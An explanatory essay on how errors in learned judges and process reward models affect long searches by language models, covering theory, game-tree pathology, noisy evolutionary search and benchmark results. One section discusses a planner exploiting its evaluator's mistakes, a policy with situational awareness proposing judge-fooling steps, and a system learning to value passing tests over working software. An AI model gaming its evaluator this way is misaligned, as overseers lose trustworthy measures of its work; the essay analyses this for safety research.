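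Errors don't accumulate because an inflated score that sends the walk to a partial solution too often also sends it back from there too often, and the two effects cancel exactly. The link between any partial solution and the one before it has the same weight in both directions, which is the policy's probability of writing the longer solution multiplied by the longer solution's score. In the long run, a walk of this kind visits each position in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished answer has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to its probability under the policy multiplied by its final score, which is the target distribution. Mistaken scores along the way affect how long the walk takes to reach this distribution, but they don't change the share of visits each finished answer gets.

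Rohatgi and colleagues prove this under two assumptions. The scores of finished answers must be exact, and the score of every partial solution must be within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the walk then needs about H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves to get close to the target. It ends on a finished answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so the program may have to run it many times. For a fixed ε, this brings the total to about H³ moves. A known modification reduces the total to about H².

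For 20 steps and a judge that is always within a factor of two, the formula gives 6,400 moves per run and at most about 320 runs on average. That is far more than the 20 steps needed to go straight to the end, but the computation grows as a power of the length, whereas the computation for sampling whole answers can grow exponentially. Some of the extra moves are unavoidable for a walk like this one, because even with exact scores it goes back as often as forward, and a random walk needs about H² moves to cover a distance of H.

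The experiments are small, but they mostly agree with the theory. With a trained judge on the three-letter task, VGB stayed closer to the target than forward-only sampling, and its advantage grew with the length of the string. In another task, a language model with half a billion parameters had to write 32-token sentences without the letter e, using a judge that only checked whether an e had already appeared. VGB's sentences were more coherent. When the same model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB came closer to the right distribution of lengths but was no better on two other measures. The improvements usually required extra computation.

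### What the guarantee requires

The requirement on relative error is very strict. After a correct first step in the 20-step proof, the chance that the policy finishes alone is about 1 in 19 trillion. A judge accurate to within a factor of two would have to estimate that chance at between 1 in 38 trillion and 1 in 9.5 trillion. A dead end has a value of exactly zero, so any positive score for it violates the requirement. For the n-queens puzzle, a program that met the requirement quickly on every board could tell which placements can be completed, which is an NP-complete problem.

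Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result for a judge whose relative error is small only on average over the partial solutions that lead to the target's answers. This result also allows errors in the final scores. Under these conditions, VGB no longer matches the target, but it gives most of the successful answers a reasonable share of the probability they should have. If a final check is available, best-of-n can pick out a success from VGB's output. The proved running time grows with H⁵. For 20 steps, a factor of two and a 10 percent allowance for missed answers, the formula gives about 2 trillion moves, ignoring constant factors. They did not try to make this bound tight, and VGB may do much better in practice.

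Three assumptions that sound more natural turn out to be too weak for any efficient algorithm to guarantee a useful result:

- a small average relative error on the policy's ordinary output
- a limit on the absolute error of the scores
- a small mean squared error in the logarithm of the scores.

A judge can have a small absolute error and still be unable to tell a right step from a wrong one. In the 20-step proof, a judge that scored every first step 0.001 would be off by at most 0.001, but it would give right and wrong steps the same score.

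Developers usually train such judges on rollouts from the policy by minimizing the squared error of the predicted outcome. This limits absolute error on the policy's ordinary output, but it does not ensure accurate ratios on the rare partial solutions that are most important to recognize in a long search. Rohatgi and colleagues do not establish when standard training meets their conditions.

This result shows that errors in judging steps don't have to ruin a long search. If the judge's relative error is bounded, the search can correct for it with a manageable amount of extra computation. The result doesn't establish that such judges exist for difficult tasks, and the 1-in-19-trillion case suggests that for some tasks they would be very hard to train.

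### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Researchers studying computer games ran into a similar problem around 1980. A chess program typically looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions. It then works backwards, taking the highest score at its own moves and the lowest at its opponent's, a procedure called minimax. Almost everyone believed that looking further ahead led to better moves.

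Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that for an infinite class of artificial games, the quality of a program's decisions approaches that of random choice as it looks further ahead without reaching the end of the game. This happens because taking the highest and lowest of many noisy scores, level after level, makes it increasingly likely that all the available moves receive the same score. Donald Beal found the same effect in another model in 1980, and researchers came to call it pathology.

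Judea Pearl had invented a simple game that shows it. The players start with a board of randomly placed zeros and ones. They take turns cutting it in half and throwing one half away, until one square is left, and its number decides the winner. The number of ones on the remaining board is a sensible score, and it becomes much more accurate toward the end. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, calculated how often a program using this score makes the right choice when only one of its two moves wins. Nau then simulated a variant in which the quality of a position changes gradually, so that neighbouring positions tend to be similarly good. With 14 moves left, the results were as follows:

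| Moves looked ahead | Right choice in Pearl's game | Right choice in the gradual game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 4 | 58% | 92% |
| 8 | 56% | 96% |
| 12 | 50% | 98% |
| 13 (reaches the end) | 100% | 100% |

The two games have the same rules and scoring method and differ only in how the numbers on the board are related. That difference determines whether looking ahead helps or harms.

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) returned to the question of lookahead pathology with simulations and real games. According to a summary in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), it found that pathology is strongest when each position offers many moves, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the score can take only a few values. Many moves and few values each make ties more likely after several rounds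 of taking the highest and lowest scores.

Chess offers many moves, but it largely avoids the pathology because strong positions usually lead to more strong positions and chess programs use finely graded scores. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, adds that the early models misrepresented the errors. Beal's model assumed that a program is equally likely to mistake a win for a loss at any depth. In a real game, positions further down are often clearly won or lost, so a moderate error in the score doesn't make a win look like a loss. When Luštrek modeled errors in this way, the pathology disappeared even when neighbouring positions were unrelated.

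Exact information in the middle of the game also helps. Pearl argued that a scoring method must become over 50 percent more accurate with each level to avoid pathology, and that early wins and losses can provide this improvement because their values are certain. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 1985) tested the idea on Pearl's game by adding a rule that recognizes some positions as already won, such as a board with a full row of ones. The new score eliminated the pathology in every case where the original score had produced it.

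Nau and colleagues found pathology in real games: two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that it can also occur in Monte Carlo tree search, even with a perfect scoring method, in games where every move but one gives up a win. However, the proof requires the search to explore almost without regard to the scores. For a search of 1,000 positions, the exploration setting must be at least about 8,500, while scores lie between −1 and 1. Their experiments suggest that the problem also appears under a wide range of other conditions.

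A model searching for a proof has no opponent, so the minimax theorem does not apply to it directly. But looking further ahead can also make searches without an opponent worse. Luštrek found that it often did so in pathfinding on maps from commercial computer games, although the effect was not very strong. The effect came partly from the way the program learned as it went, and partly because a program looking further ahead also planned less often. *Thinking Too Much*, a study of the same subject, describes this pathology in pathfinding as a practical problem.

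The comparison with chess suggests that a long AI search should be safest on tasks like software that improves through many small changes. Such a task resembles the gradual game, because versions close to a good one are usually good too. A proof that one wrong step ruins is closer to Pearl's game. This is an analogy, but it suggests that the structure of the task can matter as much as the accuracy of the judge.

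### Evolutionary search with noisy scores

The most precise results on repeated selection under noise are about evolutionary algorithms. The simplest one keeps a single string of n bits. In each round it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. These algorithms score complete strings, so the results cover noise over many rounds but not the added difficulty of judging unfinished work.

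In the OneMax problem, the score is the number of ones in a bit string, and the algorithm can correct the bits in any order. In LeadingOnes, the score is the number of ones before the first zero, so after an early mistake, no later bits count. Researchers add noise by randomly altering the string with probability p before each scoring.

*Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (2017) proves that the algorithm's expected running time on OneMax stays polynomial as long as the error rate p is at most of order (log n)/n. Above that level, it grows faster than any polynomial. *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018) proves that the algorithm's expected time on LeadingOnes is of order n² multiplied by an exponential factor, whose exponent is of order pn² until it levels off at order n. The time therefore stays polynomial only if p is at most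 of order (log n)/n². For a string of 100 bits, ignoring constants, these limits are roughly one error in 22 scorings for OneMax and one in 2,200 for LeadingOnes.

The reason is similar to the pruning arithmetic. Without noise, the algorithm needs about n² rounds to set all n bits correctly in order. If a scoring error can destroy much of its progress, errors have to be rare throughout those rounds. The 2018 paper shows that a modest change, making several copies per round and keeping the best, lets the algorithm tolerate much more noise, provided it makes at least 3.42 log n copies, or about 16 for 100 bits.

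Another remedy is to accept a new string only if it beats the old one by a set margin. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) observes that most real improvements are small, so many apparent ones are only noise, and a worse string can replace a better one. Requiring a margin reduces this risk.

The low thresholds above apply to versions of the algorithm that score the current string again in every round, in case the old score was wrong. But each new scoring gives the algorithm another chance to underrate a good string and replace it with a worse one. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) analyzes a version that keeps the original score instead. Its proofs and experiments indicate that even quite strong noise then has little effect on the running time, as long as errors become at least somewhat rarer as the problem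 grows.

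## Does an unreliable judge keep the search close to the policy?

The optimist's reply claims both that a search with an unreliable judge makes little progress on its task and that its output stays close to what the policy would normally produce. The first claim can be true while the second is false. A search can fail to prove a theorem and still end with a text that the policy would almost never write in one attempt. Tests of the policy's ordinary output would then reveal little about what the search produces.

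### Random errors and consistent errors

Suppose the judge gives every candidate a fresh random number. Which candidate wins then has nothing to do with what the candidates contain. If p(y) is the policy's probability of writing step y, the probability that the winner is y is

Σᵢ P(candidate i wins) × p(y) = p(y).

The selected step has the same distribution as an unselected one, so its KL divergence from the policy is zero. The total is a sum over rounds, so it is still zero after 20 rounds or 1,000. The search wastes most of its candidates, but its output is exactly as safe as the policy's own.

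A judge that scores each step by its length moves the output as far from the policy as one that ranks steps perfectly by quality, provided no lengths tie. The best-of-n formula uses only the winner's rank, so it holds for any score that depends on the text alone and has no ties. Twenty rounds with 16 candidates move the output by 36.7 nats under either judge. If step lengths are independent and follow a bell curve, the length judge produces a proof about 7.9 standard deviations longer than the policy's average. Without search, the policy would write one that long about once in 700 trillion attempts. If length is unrelated to correctness, the proof is no more likely to be right than one written without search.

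Real judges fall between these cases. The toy model from the discussion of accumulating errors can include both kinds of error by setting

score = a × quality + b × bias + c × noise.

Bias here means any property other than quality that consistently raises the score, such as length. The three parts are independent, each follows a standard bell curve, and a² + b² + c² = 1. Choosing the highest of 16 scores then improves quality by 1.77a standard deviations per round. The distance from the policy depends on a² + b², the share of score variation that comes from the text.

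| Share of variation from quality / bias / noise | Gain in quality per round | Gain in bias per round | Distance after 20 rounds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0 / 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 36.7 |
| 0 / 100% / 0 | 0 | 1.77 | 36.7 |
| 0 / 0 / 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% / 0 / 75% | 0.88 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 16.4 |
| 25% / 75% / 0 | 0.88 | 1.53 | 36.7 |
| 50% / 50% / 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 36.7 |

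Three of these judges have the same correlation with quality, 0.5, and make the same progress, but they move the output by 8, 16 and 37 nats. We can't distinguish them by measuring accuracy alone.

The distance matters because it limits how much more common a rare output can become. If the policy produces a harmful output once in a million attempts, moving zero nats leaves that rate unchanged, but moving 8 nats could raise it to about 63 percent in the worst case, when all the movement goes toward that output.

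Reducing noise can also increase the distance. A developer could average many independent scores of each step from the 25/25/50 judge, which would remove the noise and make it equivalent to the judge in the last row. The search would improve its work faster, but it would also exploit the bias more and move more than twice as far from the policy.

### Which errors learned judges make

Most trained judges give the same text the same score every time, so all their errors depend on the text, but some of these errors behave like noise. If a judge scores two phrasings of one argument 0.6 and 0.8 for no discernible reason, selection changes the phrasing but not the argument. The divergence from the policy may then be large over exact texts but close to zero over the arguments they express. Errors push a search in a particular direction only when a whole class of texts shares them.

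*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model with such an error. During training, the model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Any search that used it would tend to select responses that contain them, whatever the subject. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common such preferences are.

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyze both kinds of error. They model a judge's score as the true value plus a fixed bias of limited size plus random noise, and assume both errors are largest early in a solution. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the right answer, and a dead end otherwise. They prove a lower bound on the probability that at least one dead end outscores every viable candidate.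 The risk grows with the number of dead ends, because each one is another chance of an extreme score.

Suppose the judge has no bias, and viable steps are better than dead ends by one standard deviation of its noise. If 2 of 16 candidates are dead ends, a dead end gets the top score about 1.6 percent of the time. If 14 of 16 are dead ends, this happens about 56 percent of the time, so the same judge is much less useful with a weak policy. Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but it also adds dead ends. Keeping several partial solutions helps, because several dead ends must then outscore every viable candidate. Joo and Klabjan show that this doesn't remove the problem, however.

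This part of their analysis supports the optimist's first claim and is compatible with the second. In the harder case, a random choice would pick a viable step 12.5 percent of the time, and even the noisy judge raises that to 44 percent. Over 20 such steps, the chance of remaining viable rises from about one in a quintillion to about one in 11 million. The search almost always fails, but it does better than the policy alone.

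More generally, independent noise added to true values can't make the selected candidate worse on average than a randomly chosen one, because a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of winning. Results below the level of unselected work are therefore a sign of bias. A decline that stays above that level is weaker evidence, since noise with rare but very large errors can also cause one. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, by Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, applied the tree search style of the game-playing program AlphaZero to language models and found that accuracy on GSM8K and the Game of 24 dropped as the search budget increased. In the toy model, more candidates always help when the noise is bell-shaped and constant in size, so such noise would not explain the drop. The result suggests consistent errors, or errors that grow as the search proceeds, although other parts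 of the tree search could be at fault.

Joo and Klabjan also tested random error by adding noise to a judge's scores on 100 competition-style mathematics problems from MATH-500. The accuracy of an ordinary beam search fell by 12.7 percent in relative terms when the added noise had a standard deviation of 1, and by 16.9 percent when it was 3. Even noise that they call extreme therefore left most of the accuracy intact. This fits the derivation above, in which a search with a random judge falls only to the policy's own performance. A small amount of noise raised accuracy from 71 to 73 percent, but that is a difference of two problems, and elsewhere the paper puts the accuracy without noise at 76 percent.

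To limit the harm from consistent errors, they keep partial solutions that differ from one another. A judge tends to make the same mistake on similar solutions, so a single error can mislead the whole search if it keeps only near-copies of one overrated idea. Their method adds up the scores of the solutions it keeps and subtracts a penalty for similarity. If B is the assumed size of the shared error, the penalty is 2B for two identical solutions and about 1.4B for two unrelated ones. With 64 partial solutions on MATH-500, this raised beam search's accuracy from 66.4 to 70.2 percent with one small language model and from 76.6 to 78.8 percent with another.

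The paper's reported average improvement of 17 to 35 percent depends heavily on two sets of 30 competition problems on which accuracy was very low. On one of them, accuracy rose from 4.4 to 8.9 percent, which counts as a doubling. The gains on larger collections are real but modest. Variety helps most when an error affects one cluster of similar candidates, and it may help less when the judge has a preference, such as for length, that affects every kind of candidate.

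### High scores for unfamiliar work

A judge can also make consistent errors because work is unlike anything in its training data. Even if it scores such work too low as often as too high, a search keeps the steps it scored too high. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary uncertainty about how a solution will turn out, which better training can't remove. A judge's training data may barely constrain its score for an unfamiliar step, so that equally well-trained versions of the judge would disagree.

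Song and colleagues estimate that disagreement by scoring the same text several times with different random parts of the judge's network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. They tested two process reward models on solutions by two language models, using 50 MATH-500 problems and ten runs for each pairing. The judges' scores varied considerably more on solutions from a model unlike those that produced their training data, and those searches were less accurate.

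In one example, a judge scored a step containing a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct alternative at 0.76, so a search that relied on the scores would have kept the wrong step. The variance was 0.032 for the wrong step (a standard deviation of about 0.18) and 0.001 for the correct one (about 0.03). The wrong step's lead of 0.09 was half its standard deviation, so a program that measured this spread would have had a reason to distrust the score.

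Song and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first covers a search that ignores uncertainty. Let ε be the chance that a step has at least one unfamiliar candidate, ρ the minimum chance that the judge then chooses wrongly, and Δ the minimum reduction in the final chance of success from each wrong choice. After T steps, the expected chance of success has fallen by at least

T × ε × ρ × Δ.

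With ε at 10 percent, ρ at one half and Δ at 5 percentage points, the loss is 5 points over 20 steps and 50 points over 200. The loss can't grow at this rate forever, because after 400 steps it would exceed 100 points. At some point a further mistake has to add less to the loss, if only because the search has already failed.

The second theorem covers a search that averages several versions of the judge and uses more of them at later steps. If the number of versions grows in proportion to the step number, the loss is at most of order ε√(T log T), which grows more slowly than T. However, the theorem assumes that the average over versions equals the true value, so that every error is random. If all versions share a bias toward long steps, averaging does not remove it.

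The guarantee is also weak for searches of realistic length. With ε at 10 percent and one more version at each step, the main term of the bound on the loss after 20 steps is about 260 percentage points, which rules out nothing. Using 100 times as many versions would reduce it to 26 points. The formula also adds an uncertainty bonus to each score, but every candidate at a given step gets the same bonus, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and all of the benefit in the theorem comes from averaging.

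The practical method scores every candidate seven times. Besides averaging the scores, it identifies candidates whose scores vary widely and scores the promising ones again before deciding how many continuations to generate from each. Another version trains a small controller to set these amounts during the search. Song and colleagues tested both on 15 pairings of a language model and a judge, with budgets from 4 to 256 candidate solutions. Averaged over all pairings and budgets, the version with a controller solved about 72 percent of MATH-500, compared with 65 percent for beam search and 69 percent for the best competing method.

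The simpler version without the uncertainty estimates scored 2.1 points lower when the language model and the judge both came from the Qwen family. It scored 4.3 and 6.8 points lower in two pairings with an older judge from a different source. This is what one would expect if unfamiliar work is part of the problem, although the pattern rests on only three pairings.

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, a separate paper that uses the same name for its method, reports a negative result. It describes the same failure, in which larger budgets lead the search to unfamiliar states with misleadingly high scores. Its method trains a second model to predict when the judge is unreliable, and explores more continuations where the predicted uncertainty is high. The second model did well on new examples resembling its training data, but in an actual search the method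 only matched beam search. With language models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, performance got worse as the search used more computation.

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* suggests that this happens because the search leads both models to cases that neither learned to handle. A trained estimate of the judge's reliability is also learned, so it can fail on the same cases. The two papers measure uncertainty differently, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they give reason to doubt that a search can detect its own worst errors.

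### Will a planner find its evaluator's mistakes?

Alignment researchers disagree about how far this problem extends. Some argue that any system that searches for highly rated plans will end up exploiting its evaluator. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and no evaluator people can build will score them all correctly. The winner's curse, which is mild for a person choosing among three projects, becomes severe for a system comparing a vast number of plans. On this view, developers should build systems that pursue the goal itself, generate a few sensible plans and have no incentive to look for plans that exploit an evaluator's errors.

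Critics reply that this only moves the problem. If a system considers just three plans, some earlier process selected those three, and that process may have favored the wrong thing. Training a system to care about a goal directly can also go wrong. For example, a system meant to value working software may instead learn to value software that passes tests. They add that an evaluator only needs to be good enough that this particular planner can't find its flaws. They also doubt that anyone has a safe method that works as well as planning.

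Optimists also object that predictions about the distant future are so uncertain that a planner maximizing them would mostly select noise. Small errors in its goal would then average out instead of growing. The derivation above shows that this objection works if evaluation errors are independent from plan to plan, but fails if many plans share a feature that the evaluator overrates.

Much of the disagreement concerns an idealized planner that compares every possible plan. A search built on a language model compares only the plans that the model proposes. Choosing among 16 candidates makes any step at most 16 times more likely, so the search will almost certainly never encounter a judge-fooling step that the model writes once in a billion tries. But if slightly longer or more confident steps score slightly higher, every round can push the work further in that direction. The search is therefore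 likely to find the judge's mistakes when it can approach them gradually, but unlikely to find isolated ones.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR.AI, says that exploitation of a flawed helper model depends on the main system's incentive and ability. The incentive is strong when the helper supplies the signal that the main system is optimized for, as a judge does in a search. The ability depends partly on computing power. The essay also mentions situational awareness, a system's understanding of its own circumstances. Such awareness could undermine the reassurance from the factor of 16, because a policy that understood how its judge worked might often propose steps that fool the judge, which the search would then find easily.

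### Strange output and competent harm

A search can move far from the policy without becoming dangerous. The proof that is 7.9 standard deviations too long is extremely unusual, but it's mostly a nuisance. The catastrophes that pessimists describe usually involve a system that plans over many steps and understands the world well enough for those steps to work. Suppose a harmful plan has 50 steps, and the policy gets each one right 80 percent of the time. The whole plan then succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. Using a judge that recognizes right steps among 16 candidates makes success almost certain, while using one that rewards length leaves the odds at one in 70,000, even if it moves the output just as far from the policy.

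The best version of the optimist's argument is that a long harmful plan needs accurate judgments of unfinished work for the same reasons that a long useful plan does, so noise that prevents one should also hinder the other. This argument does not require the search to stay near the policy.

The danger then depends on what the judge gets wrong. If it overrates a plan because it wrongly predicts that the plan will work, the plan will tend to fail when someone carries it out, which partly limits the effect of the error. If the judge correctly predicts that a plan will work but overlooks the damage it would do, the plan can still succeed despite the error. A judge is therefore dangerous when it accurately predicts what will work but is consistently wrong about what is acceptable. Its average accuracy might look no better than that of a judge with the opposite weaknesses.

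Incompetent output can also cause harm if the search controls an agent that acts in the world. One wrong command can delete a company's database or publish private files, even if the rest of the agent's plan is wrong. The main limit on this damage is what the agent has permission to do, and a noisier judge does not lower that limit.

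## Do searches guided by learned judges stall in practice?

Searches guided by learned judges often stall when they use small language models. In experiments from 2025, they beat independent attempts at small budgets but gained less from each increase and sometimes fell behind, mainly because the judge discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. Later methods recovered some of the loss by relying less on single scores, and in 2026 a guided search outperformed independent attempts on competition mathematics.

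Except for DeepSeek-R1, the models in these experiments had at most 72 billion parameters, and all of them are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. The results show how a judge can hold a search back, but they don't establish a limit for current systems. Most of the solutions also had fewer than 20 steps, so the experiments mainly tested the effect of considering more candidates, not of running the search for many more rounds.

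### More candidates, smaller gains

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with independent sampling on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and trained two judges from each. One judge predicted whether a partial solution would end in the right answer, and the other predicted whether its steps were correct.

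At each step, the search generated eight continuations of every partial solution it had kept, then kept the highest-scoring eighth of all the continuations. With a sample size of 1, it kept one of eight continuations at each step and returned one answer. With a sample size of 32, it kept 32 of 256 and returned 32 answers.

On GSM8K, the search with the step-correctness judge started more than 20 percentage points ahead of independent sampling. It had lost that lead by a sample size of 16, and at 32 it was about 5 points behind. On MATH, the search with the success predictor lost its lead at a sample size of only 4. The table shows the search's lead over independent sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. Rows marked "unseen" cover difficulty levels that were absent from the training data.

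| MATH problems | Success predictor, 1 sample | Success predictor, 32 samples | Step judge, 1 sample | Step judge, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, unseen | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unseen | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

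At 32 samples, the search trails independent sampling most on hard and unfamiliar problems, where a search should be most useful. It also writes about eight times as much text as independent sampling for the same number of samples. Its early lead therefore comes from extra computation as well as good judgment, and it later falls behind even with that extra computation.

### A right answer somewhere among 32

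These figures measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned answer is right. Coverage favors methods whose answers vary. Independent attempts make different mistakes, but the answers from a beam search often share their early steps, so one early mistake can make them all wrong.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts. With 32 independent attempts, its coverage, the chance that at least one is right, is 97 percent. Now suppose a search returns 32 answers that all build on the same early step, and that step is wrong 20 percent of the time. In the best case, every answer is right whenever the step is right, and coverage is 80 percent. That is 17 points lower than with independent attempts, but a randomly picked answer is right 80 percent of the time instead of 10 percent.

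Which comparison matters depends on whether a final check can reliably pick out the right answer. Yu and colleagues point out that with such a check, as in automatic theorem proving, coverage equals accuracy, so the search's deficit at 32 samples means lower accuracy. Without one, the single-sample results are more informative, and there the search was ahead at every level of difficulty.

Yu and colleagues also examined why searches failed when they used the success predictor and kept 8 of 64 candidates per step. They counted a candidate as good if at least one trial completion reached the right answer, with 4 completions per candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. Between 77 and 89 percent of the failed searches produced good candidates at some step but discarded all of them. In the rest, the model produced no good candidates at some step.

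That definition of "good" is generous. If all 64 candidates at a step had the same 1 percent chance of success, the judge's choice would make no difference. Each candidate would have about a 15 percent chance of passing the test with 16 completions, and a search that keeps eight would have about a 28 percent chance of keeping none that passed. That would count as a failure of selection, so on hard problems some of the reported failures may be bad luck.

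The researchers replaced the judge's strict ranking with a lottery that favored higher scores. In its flattest version, the highest-scoring candidate would be only about 10 percent more likely to win than the lowest if scores run from 0 to 1, so the choice was almost uniform. Yet the search kept at least one good candidate more often than with the strict ranking, by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and 11.2 on both sets of unseen problems, a difference that luck doesn't explain. The top eight candidates probably resembled one another and shared the same errors, a problem that Joo and Klabjan address by favoring variety. However, the researchers tested each selection separately and didn't establish that a random search would solve more problems.

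A second change, which bears directly on the optimist's premise, was to have the model finish each partial solution once and have the same judge score the finished version. Relying on that score alone improved selection by 1.7 points on MATH and by 6.0 on unseen level 4 problems. The judge gave better guidance about a step after seeing one possible ending than from the unfinished work alone, even though the search might never produce that ending.

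Yu and colleagues did not test larger judges or more training data, and they suspect that noisy labels weakened their step-correctness judge.

### Twenty-three collections of problems

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested whether tree search finds a better single answer than best-of-n. They used 23 collections of problems, from simple word problems to the AIME, a difficult American competition. They paired Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the matching 7B process reward model from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' work on training such judges.

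| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) | Runs that reached an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Beam search, 4 partial solutions kept | 71.9% | 210 | 96.5% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 | 97.8% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 | 52.7% |

Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly from best-of-8, although they generated about 2.6 and 11 times as many tokens, respectively. For this model and judge, the additional search neither helped nor hurt much.

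Greedy best-first search did much worse. It stores every unfinished solution and always extends the one with the highest score, wherever that is in the tree. Nearly half of its runs ended without an answer, which is the clearest case of wandering in these experiments. This may be because short, simple openings contain little that could be wrong, so they keep high scores and the search keeps returning to them. A version with a bonus for longer unfinished solutions finished only slightly more often, in 57.1 percent of runs.

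Search did better on some benchmarks than the averages suggest. Monte Carlo tree search scored 31.7 percent on one collection of multiple-choice science questions, where best-of-8 scored 74.0. Without that collection, tree search averages 73.0 percent and best-of-8 averages 72.6. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have 30 problems each, tree search solved 15 problems in total and best-of-8 solved 9. Beam search solved 9 of the 30 problems from 2024, while eight independent attempts at each problem produced a right answer for only 7. These counts are small, but they fit the pessimist's expectation that search helps most where single attempts usually fail.

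Many of the other collections left little room for improvement. On nine of the 23, best-of-8 was within about two points of a perfect choice among the same eight answers. Across all 23, a perfect choice would have averaged 79.8 percent, so the judge's mistakes about finished work also lowered the average substantially.

Cinquin and colleagues attribute the weak results to unreliable scores for unfinished work. The correlation between the judge's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also generally lower on kinds of problems the judge had not trained on.

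This decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a judge that knew the exact value of every partial solution would show a lower correlation early on, when less of the outcome has been decided. A correlation over many problems can also come from recognizing which problems are easy, which doesn't help a search choose between two steps in the same solution. The figures therefore can't simply replace r in the earlier toy model, where r described how well a judge ranks competing steps.

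Failure with one pairing of model and judge refutes the claim that adding a good publicly available judge to a tree search reliably improves results, but it can't show how often such failures occur. Cinquin and colleagues reasonably expect the same outcome from other judges with the same weaknesses, but which judges have those weaknesses remains unknown.

### Language models as judges

Process reward models are specialized, mostly for mathematics. A general language model that writes a verdict can judge many kinds of work and explain its reasons. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the JETTS benchmark to test whether such models can guide other models. They tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the work of eight models with 6.7 to 72 billion.

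In one task, the judge picked the best of ten finished answers. In another, it guided a beam search through mathematics or programming problems. Each line counted as a step, and the judge chose five of ten candidates each time. The judge was warned that the work might be unfinished and asked to consider whether it was likely to lead to a correct solution.

The benchmark measures how much of the possible improvement a judge achieves:

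helpfulness = (accuracy with the judge − accuracy of the default answer) / (accuracy with perfect choices − accuracy of the default answer).

The default answer is the one the model produces when it always picks the most likely next token. A judge that adds nothing scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Judge | Choosing among finished answers | Guiding beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic, 70 billion parameters | 0.177 | 0.132 |
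| SFR-Judge, 70 billion | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Skywork-Critic, 8 billion | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| Best outcome reward model | 0.113 | not tested |
| Process reward model, 7 billion | not tested | 0.195 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

The largest language-model judges chose among finished work at least as well as outcome reward models, which score whole answers. In beam search, they did worse than a process reward model a tenth of their size, and even that model achieved only a fifth of the possible improvement. For example, if the default answer were right 60 percent of the time and perfect choices would raise this to 80 percent, the process reward model would reach about 64 percent and the best language-model judge about 63 percent.

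The two columns cover different tasks. The test on finished answers included following written instructions, where the judges helped most, while the beam search covered only mathematics and code, so the lower scores in beam search don't prove that unfinished work is harder to judge. Zhou and colleagues made a more direct comparison by having the model complete each partial solution before the judge saw it. In mathematics, this helped seven of the ten judges, sometimes doubling or tripling their helpfulness, and slightly hurt the other three. In code, it helped five and hurt five. The judges that gained were generally those good at judging finished answers, since seeing an ending helps only if the judge can tell whether it is right. Weaker judges often did better with short fragments.

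No judge reliably helped with code, and larger judges were generally no better at it. One judge with 70 billion parameters, Skywork-Critic, did produce a statistically significant gain when it guided beam search on code. The judges could not run the programs, so the result is little evidence about searches that can run them.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a different kind of sequential search, in which the judge critiques a complete draft and the model revises it, up to nine times. No judge made this method outperform both the default answer and a simple choice among ten answers. The critiques often praised the style of a wrong answer or complained about trivial flaws in a right one, and some revisions made right answers wrong.

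### What DeepSeek abandoned, and what came later

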